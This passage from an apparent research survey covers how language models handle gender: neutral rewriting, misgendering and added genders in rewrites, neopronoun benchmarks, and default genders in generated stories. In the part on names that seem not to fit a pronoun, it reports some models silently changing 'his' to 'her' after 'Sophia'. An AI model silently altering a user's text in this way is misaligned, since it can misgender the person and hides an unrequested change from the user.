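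Gender can also distinguish two people. *Evaluating Gender Bias in the Translation of Gender-Neutral Languages into English* (Rarrick, Naik and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "She gave him her umbrella", which becomes "They gave them their umbrella". The reader can no longer tell from the pronouns whose umbrella it was. Because each person can be female, male or neutral, the sentence has nine possible versions, and some of them, such as "She gave them her umbrella", keep the owner clear. To write those versions, a program has to identify which pronouns refer to the same person. The simple rules work because they make everyone neutral, which doesn't require this step.

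Repeating the name, as in "Maria told the engineers Maria had failed," would make the first example clear again. But this is as stiff as repeating "the doctor" in the clinic's message, and many sentences don't include a name to repeat.

Recasting the sentence as "Maria told the engineers about having failed" sounds more natural, but this is harder to automate than replacing words. A freer edit, such as "Maria admitted failure to the engineers", is smoother still but can shift the meaning, since "admitted" suggests a reluctance that "told" does not. Recasting can also raise the word error rate. If the reference is the ambiguous seven-word version, "about" and "having" in the first rewrite count as two wrong words, an error rate of 29%, while the misleading sentence scores zero.

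The remaining option is to leave "she" alone. If Maria goes by "she", the original sentence is accurate and clear. But it still states her gender, which matters if the writer wanted to conceal it. If the "she" was somebody's guess, the guess also stays in the text.

Readers can often tell from context whether "they" is singular. Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, had 73 people and more than 40 model configurations classify uses of "they" in 174 Reddit comments as plural, singular for a specific person, or singular for nobody in particular. The best model, Kimi K3, was right 94.5% of the time, although it did worse on the specific singular than on the plural. A majority vote of the participants chosen for their background in English or linguistics was right 86.2% of the time. Some of the human errors came from the instructions, which counted "everyone" as plural.

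These figures probably understate the confusion a rewriter would cause. The Reddit users could avoid "they" where it would mislead, while a rewriter puts it wherever "he" or "she" used to be. Hartmann also left out the uses that were completely ambiguous.

A more careful program could rewrite only the ambiguous sentences, but it would have to identify them first. Hartmann also tested whether OpenAI's GPT-5 would open the surrounding discussion when a comment alone did not make clear what "they" meant. It did so in 28 of the 34 cases that needed it, but also in 78 that did not. When the prompt told it to be more cautious, it opened the discussion in only 14 of the 34. A rewriting program that made the same errors would either change many sentences that were already clear or miss most of the unclear ones.

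### Rewriting by prompted language models

A general-purpose language model can also rewrite gendered sentences as neutral ones by following written instructions. GATE X-E tests this with English translations from Turkish, Finnish, Hungarian and Persian, whose pronouns have no gender. A "she" in the translation may therefore be a guess, or it may follow from a word such as "mother" in the source. Rarrick and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to list the people in each sentence, check whether the source stated their gender (which the 2021 rewriters did not do), and neutralize only the words for people whose gender was not stated.

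When only pronouns needed to change, GPT-4's neutral version matched the reference exactly in 96% to 99% of cases, depending on the language and the genders in the original. When the sentence or its source contained gendered nouns, it matched in 45% to 76% of cases. Some of the versions that didn't match were still good, such as one that used "Chairperson" where the reference had "Honored President". But an annotator reviewing the Turkish errors found that about half of the faulty neutral versions still had a gendered noun that GPT-4 should have replaced.

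GPT-4 also sometimes used neutral wording for people whose gender the source stated. It correctly left such sentences alone in 80% to 88% of cases for Turkish, Finnish and Hungarian, but in only 53% for Persian. Most of the failures were changes like "the man has something under their coat". Readers can still tell that he is a man, but they may think the coat belongs to someone else. If such changes count as correct, the scores for the four languages rise to between 91% and 95%.

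Prompted models can also make changes that have nothing to do with gender. Rarrick and colleagues told the older GPT-3.5 Turbo to replace gendered pronouns and change nothing else. With five examples in the prompt, it produced a perfect sentence more often than the 2021 rules did (97% to 99%, against 94% to 96%). But its word error rate was higher for three of the four languages, because it changed more words when it went wrong. In one sentence it replaced the name "Jim" with "they", and in another it dropped "I believe that", which turned an opinion into a statement of fact. The rules avoid this kind of mistake because they can only change pronouns, verbs and listed nouns.

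More recent results are harder to compare. For their neuron experiments, You and colleagues prompted Llama-3.3-70B to write neutral sentences and checked 100 by hand. The model got 96% right, and most of its errors were minor cases of neutralizing too much. That figure may be slightly high, because the researchers tried several prompts on a set of 100 sentences and reported the best one.

Rajeev P and Jagadeeshan (2026), in *IHLC at LT-EDI 2026*, describe a rewriter that came third of nine in a contest for English. They trained a model on example pairs instead of relying on a prompt. A language model, with some human checking, graded the entries on whether they removed gender assumptions, used neutral wording, and preserved meaning and fluency. Their system scored 80% on each of the three criteria. This kind of grading can credit a reworded sentence that word error rate would penalize, but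 the score then depends on the grading model's judgment.

A prompt can also limit the rewrite to particular people, which the NeuTral Rewriter could not do. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) uses online posts about personal conflicts and prompts a model to change the genders of the two main characters. A partner's gender may change too, but everyone else's must stay the same. The prompt swaps male and female, but a user could instead ask for "they" for one character only.

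How much information a rewrite removes therefore depends heavily on the instructions. The GATE X-E prompt requires the model to keep any gender that the source states. A prompt for medical texts in *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) requires the model to remove stated gender but keep all other medical content, so "66-year-old male" becomes "66-year-old patient" and "He is" becomes "They are". Without either instruction, a model may still neutralize references to some people and not others, as Kotek and colleagues saw in ordinary rewrites.

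### Grammar correctors that reject singular "they"

Some software has the opposite fault and removes a correct neutral pronoun. Grammarly, which sells a writing assistant, describes two harmful suggestions that a grammar corrector can make. The corrector may replace singular "they" with a masculine pronoun, which misgenders anyone who goes by "they", or it may mark "they" as an error, as if the word could only be plural.

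In 2023, the company's researchers Gunnar Lund, Kostiantyn Omelianchuk and Igor Samokhin tested several correctors on text with many added examples of singular "they". They used the F-score, which combines the share of a program's corrections that are right with the share of real errors it finds. The correctors' scores were 6% to 9% lower than on text without the added examples. The researchers found no comparable gap between masculine and feminine pronouns.

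The researchers suspected that the correctors had seen too few examples of singular "they" in training, so they made 63,000 more from existing training sentences. In "We invited Jordan, and she said she would come", a coreference program first groups "Jordan" with both uses of "she". Because the group refers to one person, a second program replaces its pronouns with "they" and adjusts the verbs where necessary. Any plural "they" in the training data stays unchanged. Whether Jordan goes by "she" doesn't matter here, because the sentence only teaches the corrector that "they" can refer to one named person.

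Further training on these sentences shrank the gap for one corrector, GECToR, from about 5.9% to 1.4%. The researchers made the test sentences by the same method and then reviewed them by hand, so the improvement may be smaller on text that people write.

Grammarly uses both training and fixed rules in its products. One possible rule would block every suggestion that changes "they" to "he" or "she". The corrector would then miss occasional real errors, such as when a writer who calls Jordan "she" throughout a letter types "they" once by accident.

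## What summaries and rewrites do to the gender given in a text

A reader can compare a model's rewrite or summary of a message with the original to see whether the model added, changed or dropped anyone's gender. Kotek and colleagues, four researchers at Apple, published ProText in March 2026 to allow this comparison across many kinds of text.

### How ProText works

The researchers paid 100 native English speakers from Ireland, India and the United States to write 640 messages, emails and notes, which average 66 words. Each assignment specified what kind of word to use for the main person, whether people associate that word with men, women or neither, and which pronoun to use. One writer, who was assigned a stereotypically male occupation and "she", wrote about a firefighter who is "cool under pressure". The writers could otherwise choose the content, and the researchers encouraged slang,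 sarcasm and emojis so that the texts would resemble real messages.

The main person has a name in 200 of the texts, an occupation in 180, a title such as "Dr." in 130 and a family word such as "husband" in the other 130. Each text uses "he", "she", "they" or no pronoun for this person. Of the texts with stereotyped occupations, 40 use the unexpected pronoun, such as "he" for a florist, and 20 use the expected one. The researchers left out combinations such as "mom" with "he" because the writers found them confusing.

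In late April 2025, the researchers gave every text to OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash with two prompts, one asking for "a journalistic writing style" and the other for a more humorous version. This produced 2,560 rewrites. Neither prompt asked for a summary, whereas *A Multilingual, Culture-First Approach to Addressing Misgendering in LLM Applications* tests meeting summaries.

These are the scoring rules:

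| Pronoun in the source | Pronoun in the rewrite | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "she" | "she", "they" or none | allowed |
| "she" | "he" | misgendering |
| "they" or none | "they" or none | allowed |
| "they" or none | "he" or "she" | gendering |

### Genders that the models added

When the source used "he" or "she", the models misgendered the main person in fewer than 5% of rewrites. When it used "they" or no pronoun, the models often added "he" or "she". These additions followed stereotypes, with "she" for a nurse and "he" for a doctor. For words without a strong stereotype, such as "healthcare worker", the models added "he" more often than "she".

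Gendering was most common with titles and family words, partly because the scoring counts "he" as gendering whenever the source used no pronoun, even if the person is somebody's husband. Gendering was less common with occupations, but those results are better evidence of guessing.

The models also gave genders to the writers of the messages. In English, "I" has no gender, but a journalistic rewrite puts the writer in the third person, which may require a pronoun. One writer described an argument with a park warden about hunting on the wrong land, and GPT-4o's version began "A local hunter recently found himself in a confrontation". GPT-4o could have avoided guessing, as it did when it changed another writer's "my partner" to "their partner".

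Some errors came from assuming that couples consist of a man and a woman. One text begins "Eli Thompson finished cooking dinner for the husband", and GPT-4o changed "the husband" to "her husband". Eli is usually a man's name, so the assumption about couples seems to have outweighed the name. In another text, the writer is about to marry Kelsey and looks forward to calling her "my wife". Gemini had the writer say that Kelsey would "make an honest man out of me". GPT-4o rewrote a similar announcement without adding a gender, saying that a "local resident" had announced "their engagement".

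Gemini sometimes mistook singular "they" for a plural. A roofer who "came pretty quickly" became "these guys", and a new neighbor, Mr. Jackson, became "the Jacksons". Such errors change the number of people in the story, which may matter more to a reader than their gender.

Kotek and colleagues report these errors about writers, couples and plurals separately from their main rates. They do the same for neutral nouns that became gendered, but one of their examples is doubtful. Gemini changed "Regina's spouse" to "Regina's husband", but the original also said that Regina would be happy to see "him", so "husband" added little information.

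### When "he" becomes "they"

The models also removed genders that the source had stated, as with the hairdresser whose "he" became "they". When Gemini rewrote a message asking for a florist's card, it changed "his card" to "the card" and called the florist "they". A graphic designer, whose occupation has no strong gender stereotype, went from "he" to "this person". Kotek and colleagues saw no such changes when the pronoun matched the stereotype.

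If this pattern is real, it would add to the effect of gendering. Suppose 100 messages mention a hairdresser, and 40 say "she", 10 say "he" and 50 give no gender. A model rewrites them, adding "she" to 20 of the messages that gave no gender and changing "he" to "they" in 5 others. Now 60 messages say "she" and 5 say "he", a ratio of 12 to 1 instead of the original 4 to 1. Without the five changes to "they", the ratio would have been 6 to 1.

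Replacing a gendered pronoun with "they" would take the most information from readers who had assumed the other gender. A reader who pictures hairdressers as women learns little from another "she", but would learn from a "he" that some hairdressers are men. If a summary or rewrite changes that "he" to "they", the reader may go on picturing a woman.

But there is very little evidence for the pattern. All three printed examples come from Gemini and originally used "he". None shows "she" changed to "they" for a woman in a stereotypically male job, such as the firefighter. The researchers don't say how many rewrites were neutralized. They describe neutralization alongside the errors about writers, couples and plurals, and report that the additional errors they saw made up 2.2% of the data, which would be about 56 rewrites. Neutralization probably accounts for only a small part of those.

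The choice of texts also makes the pattern easier to get by chance. ProText has 90 texts that combine an occupation with "he" or "she", and the pronoun fits a stereotype in only 20 of them. If Gemini had neutralized three of the 90 at random, it would have had a 47% chance of missing all 20. The texts about names, titles and family words provide some support for the pattern, since the researchers saw no neutralization of expected pronouns there either. A better test would use the same message about a hairdresser twice, once with "he" and once with "she", and repeat this for many occupations. It would also use current models, because OpenAI and Google have replaced both of the models in the study.

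### Whether a neutral rewrite is an error

One good reason to allow neutral rewrites is that any rewrite may leave out details, and calling a male florist "they" is not false. If researchers penalized every missing "he", they would also penalize a model for shortening a sentence so it no longer needed a pronoun.

But under these rules, a program that replaced every gendered pronoun with "they" would make no pronoun errors. A low error rate therefore shows that a model seldom adds or changes genders, but not that it preserves the ones in the source. Researchers could also report the share of stated genders that the rewrite keeps, separately for people who fit the stereotype and people who don't. The gap between those two shares would measure selective neutralization directly.

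Kotek and colleagues make an exception for people who have explicitly asked for "he" or "she", but they mention it only in a footnote because, they say, no ProText text contains such a request. They propose that anyone who adds such texts change the rule.

This exception is narrow, because people rarely state their own pronouns in everyday messages, and state someone else's even less often. The customer who wrote "his card" was not stating the florist's pronouns. The rewrite dropped information that the customer had supplied, which is a more basic problem than the moral objection some people have to calling everyone "they". The loss may matter to a reader who has to find the florist in a crowded shop, but not to one who only wants the card.

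### Whether models keep to a stated pronoun

Kotek and colleagues left neopronouns out of ProText because the models already did badly with "they". Other researchers have tested neopronouns, usually by telling the model which pronouns a person uses and checking whether it keeps using them. Lauscher, Crowley and Hovy (2022), in *Welcome to the Modern World of Pronouns*, describe pronouns as changing from a small closed class into an open set. Some pronouns may therefore be missing from a model's training data, and the model has to learn them from the text it is given.

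Each test item in *MISGENDERED* (2023) states a person's pronouns, as in "Aamari's pronouns are xe/xem/xyr/xyrs/xemself", and then gives a sentence with a blank, such as "Could you lend it to ___?" The model must fill in the correct form, in this case "xem". Models of the time averaged about 76% accuracy for "he" and "she", 31% for "they" and under 8% for neopronouns. Results varied widely between models. LLaMA-7B was right 92.5% of the time for "they" but only 16.5% of the time for neopronouns.

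Tang, Ding and colleagues repeated the test in July 2025 with five newer models (*Do They Understand Them?*, 2025). The table shows each model's accuracy in percent. The neopronoun columns are averages over eight sets, including "xe", "ze" and "thon", and the last column shows accuracy when the prompt also contained a few solved examples.

| Model | he | she | they | Neopronouns | Neopronouns, with examples |
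|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.3 | 95.2 | 98.2 | 96.8 | 97.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90.2 | 94.1 | 99.1 | 97.8 | 99.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.3 | 86.4 | 94.2 | 73.9 | 94.3 |
| Qwen-Turbo | 88.8 | 88.8 | 64.4 | 61.8 | 71.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.0 | 15.7 | 24.0 | 30.7 | 89.1 |

The best two models had almost solved this task, and Claude Sonnet 4 did better with neopronouns than with "he". DeepSeek-V3's low scores seem to come from misunderstanding what kind of answer the researchers wanted, and probably not from trouble with pronouns. It got "he" wrong four times out of five, which no capable model would do if it understood the task, and its accuracy for "he" rose to 77.9% when it was given examples. Tang and colleagues suggest instead that DeepSeek and Qwen models may have had less English in their training data.

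Some forms of a pronoun are harder for models than others. Qwen-Turbo filled in the correct pronoun 91.2% of the time when the blank was the subject of the sentence, but only 34.2% of the time when the blank needed a form like "hers" or "xyrs". A model that uses "xe" correctly may still get another form of the pronoun wrong later in the same paragraph.

This test is easier than ordinary writing, because the declaration lists every form and the blank requires a pronoun. In *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)*, Shan, Diana and Zhou (2025) instead gave 22 models the beginning of a sentence to continue. One prompt introduces a janitor who "gained some fame for aer debut novel, and", and a good continuation keeps using "aer". The researchers made 2,200 prompts by putting eleven sets of pronouns into each of 200 sentences.

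In these continuations, the strongest models were usually more than 90% accurate for "he", "she" and "they", but rarely more than 50% accurate for neopronouns such as "ae" and "thon". When a model replaced a neopronoun, it usually wrote "he" or "she", although "they" would at least have avoided stating a gender. Claude Sonnet 4 had the best average over all eleven sets, 75%, compared with 96.9% for the same sets in Tang and colleagues' test two months later.

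Part of that gap comes from how the researchers treat missing pronouns. When GPT-4o continued a sentence about an auditor who used "em", it repeated "the auditor" instead of using a pronoun. Shan and colleagues count this as a failure, whereas Kotek and colleagues would allow it. Leaving out a pronoun misgenders nobody, but Gemini 1.5 Pro got a low score because almost half of its continuations had no pronoun.

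Shan and colleagues turn the eleven accuracies into a single score, using their average μ and their standard deviation σ, a measure of how far they spread around the average:

score = 1 / (1 + σ/μ)

A model that is equally accurate for every pronoun scores 1, even if it is right only 10% of the time. A model that is right 90% of the time for "he", "she" and "they" and 50% of the time for each of the eight neopronouns scores only about 0.77, although it is more accurate for every pronoun. The score measures how even the accuracy is across pronouns, so it means little without the average accuracy.

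The full Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index is even less specific. It averages this score with six others, including measures of toxic language, stereotypes and whether changing a pronoun affects a model's answers to math problems. GPT-4o came first with 73 out of 100. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest pronoun score but only 67 overall, partly because of its low scores on stereotypes. Someone choosing a model to summarize messages about a colleague who goes by "xe" would do better to use the pronoun results instead of the overall ranking.

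### Names that seem not to fit the pronoun

Some newer models changed pronouns that they apparently treated as mistakes. One of Shan and colleagues' prompts describes Sophia as an author "best known for his book". Claude Sonnet 4 repeated the sentence with "her book" and continued from there. DeepSeek R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, wrote about whether "his" was an error, even when the researchers told it not to analyze the sentence. The researchers give these as examples and don't report how often either model did this.

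In a related test, Tang and colleagues gave models short texts that combined a name with a pronoun and asked which gender the person most likely had, based on the pronouns. When the text used "he", Claude Sonnet 4 answered "male" 98.5% of the time with a man's name but 41.7% of the time with a woman's name. Qwen2.5-72B fell from 98.3% to 52.8%, while GPT-4o stayed at 98.2%. The opposite mismatch, "she" with a man's name, affected Claude Sonnet 4 much less, and it still answered "female" 91.5% of the time.

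These results suggest that a name can influence a model's answer more than the pronoun next to it, even when the question is about the pronoun. They don't show what the models would do in a rewrite. A pronoun also doesn't prove a person's gender, so "male" is not the only defensible answer for a person named Abigail who goes by "he".

In ordinary editing, "his" after "Sophia" could well be a typing error, and many users would want the model to catch it. But it could also be correct, and then changing it to "her" would misgender Sophia. The text alone doesn't show which is right, so keeping "his" and asking about it lets the user decide. If the model silently writes "her", the sentence reads smoothly and readers are unlikely to notice that the model guessed.

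### Texts about more than one person

Most of these tests involve only one person, but summaries of meetings and email threads involve several. *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs* (2024) found that models used pronouns faithfully only when the text discussed one person. Adding one sentence about someone with a different pronoun lowered accuracy by 34%, on a task where people make almost no mistakes.

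Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, looked for the cause inside ten open models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. In one of their examples, a technician "thought that they had been having a bad day", and a customer then appears who goes by "she". The model has to complete "The technician said that ___ had completed the repair." It could reach an answer in three ways:

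- It could connect the technician with the pronoun in the first sentence, which gives "they".
- It could repeat the most recent pronoun, which gives "she".
- It could follow the stereotype for technicians, which gives "he".

The researchers copied internal numbers from one text to another and found evidence of all three processes in the models they examined this way. No single process explained the models' answers, but a combination of the three predicted between 91% and 99.5% of them. Repeating the latest pronoun was fairly separate from the other two processes. Recalling the stated pronoun and following the stereotype overlapped heavily, much like the circuits for facts and stereotypes in GKnow, so suppressing the stereotype could also make a model worse at recalling that this technician goes by "they".

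More grammatical clues don't solve the problem. Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam (2026), in *GRUFF*, ran a similar test in German, where the article and the noun also show gender. Models were nearly perfect with the German words for "he" and "she" when the text was about one person, but adding another person still sharply reduced their accuracy. In most of the errors, the models repeated the added person's pronoun. Mewes and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Gautam in which reasoning models did barely better than chance on the English version of the test.

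The texts in ProText usually concern only the main person and the writer. Kotek and colleagues noticed that when other people appeared, models could confuse their genders with the main person's, but did not measure how often this happened. ProText may therefore understate the errors in real messages.

### Two ways to score the same model

Tests of whether a model uses the pronouns stated in a text use two methods, which researchers had often assumed would give similar results. In a probability-based test, researchers put each pronoun into a blank and check which version has the lowest perplexity for the model. In a generation-based test, the model continues the text, and a program checks the first pronoun the model writes.

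Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Agree to Disagree?*, compared two tests of a model's pronoun use, one based on the pronoun it prefers in a blank and the other on the pronoun it writes when it continues the text. They converted three sets of test items to work with both methods and tested six open models from the Llama, OLMo and Mixtral families on "he", "she", "they" and "xe". The two methods gave conflicting results on 20.2% of the items, and on 24.2% of those with "xe". For example, a model could prefer "xe" in the blank but write "he" in its continuation, or the reverse.

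Much of the agreement on about 80% of items could be due to chance. If a model passed 90% of the items under each method and the two results were independent, it would pass both tests on 81% of the items and fail both on 1%, so the methods would agree 82% of the time.

Subramonian and colleagues therefore also used a correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 when one result doesn't help predict the other. For the items from *MISGENDERED*, it was close to 0 for nearly every model and pronoun. Whether a model filled a blank correctly gave almost no indication of whether it would use the right pronoun when it continued the same text. When the researchers made the blanks from sentences the models had written, the coefficient was between 0.40 and 0.76. The methods seem to agree better when the test sentences resemble what a model would write.

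This limits what the high scores in Tang and colleagues' table can show about rewriting. Filling a blank after a full declaration is a different task from writing a paragraph, and nobody knows how closely the larger commercial models' results on the two tasks match, because the comparison did not include those models.

Two of the researchers read 2,400 continuations and found that the program, which checked only the first pronoun, had missed wrong pronouns that came later. It had also sometimes counted a pronoun that belonged to a different person. Many continuations had no pronoun, and Llama-3.1-70B avoided pronouns especially often for people who went by "xe". A score that counts only wrong pronouns would make that model look respectful, although it may have been unable to use "xe".

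The readers also found misgendering that involved no pronoun. After a text gave Elizabeth's pronouns as "he/him/his", some models added that "Elizabeth is a girl". Subramonian and colleagues recommend testing models on the kind of task they will perform and checking all gendered words. Testing a rewriting tool this way means reading its rewrites in full.

Even a capable model can't yet do that reading alone. Kotek and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet label the pronouns in the ProText rewrites, then checked every label by hand. When the model labeled a rewrite as having no pronoun for the main person, it was right only 43% of the time.

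## Which gender models give to people and characters left unspecified

The gender of an invented doctor can't be wrong, because a new story, unlike a rewrite, has no source to check it against. A model's default gender only becomes visible when someone requests the same story many times and counts the results. If 95 of 100 doctors are women, the pattern is clear, even though each story is unobjectionable on its own.

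To interpret counts of the genders a model assigns, researchers have compared them with labor statistics, people's beliefs about who does which job, and stories by human writers. A model's counts can match one of these without matching the others.

### Mostly women in stories about jobs

Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, tested ten models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.2 3B. Each model wrote 75 story openings about a person in each of 106 occupations, always in a fresh conversation. The prompt asked for the main character's full name, and a program inferred the character's gender from that name. The program was right for 98.8% of the 3,000 stories that the researchers labeled by hand.

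Each model made women the main characters in roughly 65% to 80% of its stories. In 35 occupations, at least 80% of the characters were women, while only 5 were as heavily male. Women also outnumbered men in jobs that people think of as neutral or slightly male, such as lawyer.

To compare a model with the labor force, Chen and colleagues subtract the real share of men in each occupation from the share in the stories, then average the differences over all N occupations:

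deviation = (1/N) × Σ (share of men in the stories − share of men in the labor force)

Here is an example with three occupations and invented numbers:

| Occupation | Men in the labor force | Men in the stories | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 10% | 0% | −10 points |
| Lawyer | 60% | 20% | −40 points |
| Carpenter | 95% | 85% | −10 points |

The differences add up to −60 points, so the deviation is −20 points, or −0.20. The ten models' actual deviations ranged from −0.14 for Gemma 2 2B to −0.29 for Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, with GPT-4o at −0.19.

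A model can have a deviation of zero without matching the labor force, because positive and negative differences cancel out. Suppose that in its stories no nurses, 65% of lawyers and all carpenters were male. The differences would be −10, +5 and +5 percentage points, which average to zero, but the stories would be more segregated by gender than real workplaces.

### More women, in the same order

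In the table above, the stories have too few men in every occupation, but nurses are still the most female group and carpenters the most male. Chen and colleagues measured this order separately with Kendall's tau, a statistic that compares two rankings. Tau is the number of pairs of occupations that are in the same order in both rankings, minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The three occupations in the table make three pairs, all in the same order, so tau is 1 even though the share of male lawyers is 40 points too low.

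Each model's ranking resembled the ranking in labor statistics, with a tau between 0.34 and 0.66. It was even closer to a ranking based on how male or female people believe each job to be, with a tau between 0.46 and 0.74. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models follow stereotypes more closely than reality. All ten models show this difference, but it is small for GPT-4o, with a tau of 0.57 for the stereotype ratings and 0.54 for the labor statistics. Some of the difference may come from the labor statistics, which often combine jobs that the stereotype ratings keep separate, such as "writer" and "author".

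A model can easily produce a surplus of female characters and still order occupations by stereotype. Suppose some part of its training triples the odds of a female character in every story. An occupation in which 10% of the characters were women (odds of 1 to 9) would rise to 25% (3 to 9). One at 50% would rise to 75%, and one at 90% would rise to 96%. Women would become the majority in many more occupations, but the occupations would keep their order, and the connection between women and nursing would not weaken.

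### Few females among talking animals

Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, found the opposite imbalance in stories about animals. They gave six models the start of a story in which a talking animal says it must go somewhere and then arrives, and asked for up to three more sentences. They varied the animal (bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit), the destination (farm, kitchen, river or store) and the temperature setting, which made little difference. They then used a coreference program to identify the pronouns that referred to the animal.

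The models wrote 23,800 stories. The animal had a neutral pronoun or no pronoun in 57.2% of them, was masculine in 40.6%, and was feminine in 2.2%. The researchers compared these stories with 1,327 story endings written by people who answered a survey from *The Pudding*, an online magazine. The last column of this table leaves out the neutral stories and shows what share of the remaining animals were masculine.

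| Author | Neutral or no pronoun | Masculine | Feminine | Masculine share of gendered animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 78% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 97% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 97% |
| All models | 57.2% | 40.6% | 2.2% | 95% |
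| People | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 75% |

Finkley and colleagues argue that neutral wording conceals a masculine default. The models gave most of the animals in their stories no gender, but when they did choose one, it was masculine 95% of the time. Dogs were feminine in 19 of 3,400 stories and bears in 8. They also argue that relying on neutral wording makes the imbalance worse, because it leaves almost no female characters.

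The numbers support the first argument better than the second. The survey used only the river, so the fairest comparison is with the models' river stories, of which 65.6% were neutral, 31.6% masculine and 2.8% feminine. The models wrote about a fifth fewer masculine animals than people did, and about four-fifths fewer feminine ones. Neutral wording may have replaced both, but feminine animals far more often. The results for cats, which people made feminine more often than any other animal in the survey, are consistent with this. The models left 88.6% of cats without a gender, compared with 52.7% in the human stories.

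Neutral wording seems to make the masculine default less visible in these six models without causing it, though six models are too few to be sure. If neutral wording caused the imbalance, the most neutral models should be the most lopsided when they do choose a gender. OLMo 3 was the most neutral, but when it gave animals a gender, it chose masculine about as often as people did. GPT-5.1 was the least neutral, and almost all of its gendered animals were masculine.

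The neutral pronoun was also nearly always "it", and only two of the stories used "they" for a single animal. Because "it" is normal for animals but insulting for people, these results are weak evidence of how often models would choose singular "they" for a person.

### Why the two studies point in opposite directions

The prompts explain part of the contrast. Chen and colleagues asked for a full name, which nearly always suggests a gender, and excluded the few names that their program found evenly balanced, so their results could include almost no neutral characters. The animals had no names, and the model had to write only a few sentences, so it could easily repeat "the bear".

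This doesn't explain why the gendered characters were mostly female in one study and mostly male in the other. The choice of models doesn't explain it either, since both studies included GPT-4o, and its characters skewed female in one and male in the other.

Finkley and colleagues suggest that developers have trained their models to avoid bias in stories about people with jobs, which have attracted much criticism, but have overlooked animals. They did not test this conjecture by giving the models matching stories about humans. It is also hard to reconcile with their suggestion that developers use neutral wording as a safeguard against bias, because the models used neutral wording for more than half of the animals, which developers had supposedly overlooked.

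One way to test the conjecture is to compare a model before and after the training that would have contained the correction. Chen and colleagues tried this with GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model that was not trained on example answers or preferences. Men were the main characters in 82% of its stories. But GPT-2 XL also differs from GPT-4o in size and training text, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the later training.

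In October 2026, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak's *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* made a closer comparison using OLMo 3 7B, whose developer has published a copy from every stage of training. Each copy wrote 2,400 stories about people in 15 occupations without being told the characters' gender. The table shows each copy's odds of writing a female character, relative to the odds for the copy that had only learned to predict text.

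| Latest stage of training | Odds of a female character | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Example answers | 2.31 times as high | 1.72 to 3.11 |
| Pairs of better and worse answers | 2.77 times as high | 1.65 to 4.65 |
| Tasks that a program can check | 3.14 times as high | 2.14 to 4.62 |

The results agree with the conjecture in one respect, since the later training was associated with more women. The stereotyped order of occupations also persisted, and carpenters were still the least likely to be women.

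Three other findings fit less well. Before any of this training, the model already made most occupations more female than they are in the US labor force. The example answers don't explain the increase either, because they contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones, and the people they described in the 15 occupations were usually men. Finally, the last stage rewards correct solutions to tasks that a program can check, so a correction for gender is unlikely there. However, the odds may not really have risen at that stage, since the confidence intervals of the three stages overlap heavily.

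Some of the jump at the first stage could come from a change in the prompts. The first copy could not follow instructions, so Gadhia and colleagues gave it the beginning of a text to continue, while they instructed the later copies to write a story.

GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini produced mostly women in the occupation stories, but their gendered words were mostly male when they were asked for a simple story that a child could understand. This suggests that any correction by developers did not cover stories about humans in general. In *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes*, Masoudian, Escobedo and colleagues (2025) gave this prompt to five models, counted gendered words, including names, and subtracted the female share from the male share. The gap was 0.43 for GPT-4o and 0.47 for GPT-4o mini, so about 72% and 73% of the gendered words were male. The gap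 fell to 0.28 for both models when the prompt also named a trait, such as "caring", or a type of ending.

The count covers every character in a story, including any animals, so it isn't a clean test of human characters. It does show that GPT-4o doesn't produce a female majority in every kind of story. Any correction by its developers must have been narrow, affecting stories about jobs but not stories for children.

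The models could also have learned the contrast from books. Finkley and colleagues cite earlier research on children's literature in which the share of female human characters rose steadily during the twentieth century while the share of female animals did not. A model trained on those books could make human characters female more often than bears, even without any correction for gender bias.

The female majority could also be an accident of training. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) reports that leading models, when given little direction, reuse a small set of characters, including a lighthouse keeper called Elias. Fewer than 4% of the stories in OLMo 3's later training contained any of 11 unusual words typical of this kind of story, yet those stories strongly influenced what the model wrote. If a few of the names a model most often gives professionals are women's names, most of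 its professionals will be women, even if nobody intended it.

Researchers could test this directly by giving every version of OLMo 3 the same story about a bear and about a baker, with and without a request for a name. If developers had corrected only the stories about humans, later training would change the baker's gender but not the bear's.

### Personas and imagined writers

Models also differ in which gender they default to when the prompt mentions neither a job nor an animal. In *Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gnadt, Thulke and colleagues (2025) used six German prompts without any stereotype to ask eight models to describe a fictional person. Claude 3 Haiku made 93% of these personas female. Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o mini and a model called Euro made between 64% and 71% female. The other four produced more men than women, with 28% to 38% of their personas female.

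The grammatical gender of the noun in the prompt also had an effect. German has two common words for a human being of any gender, "die Person", which is grammatically feminine, and "der Mensch", which is masculine. In about 80% of GPT-4o mini's texts, the persona's gender matched the noun's. Overall, 64% of its personas were female, but if each noun appeared in half the prompts, the share was about 94% after "Person" and 34% after "Mensch". These figures may include some errors, because a German writer can call a man "sie" (she) when the pronoun refers back to "Person". To limit such errors, Gnadt and colleagues combined a word count with a second model's judgment and set aside texts on which the two disagreed.

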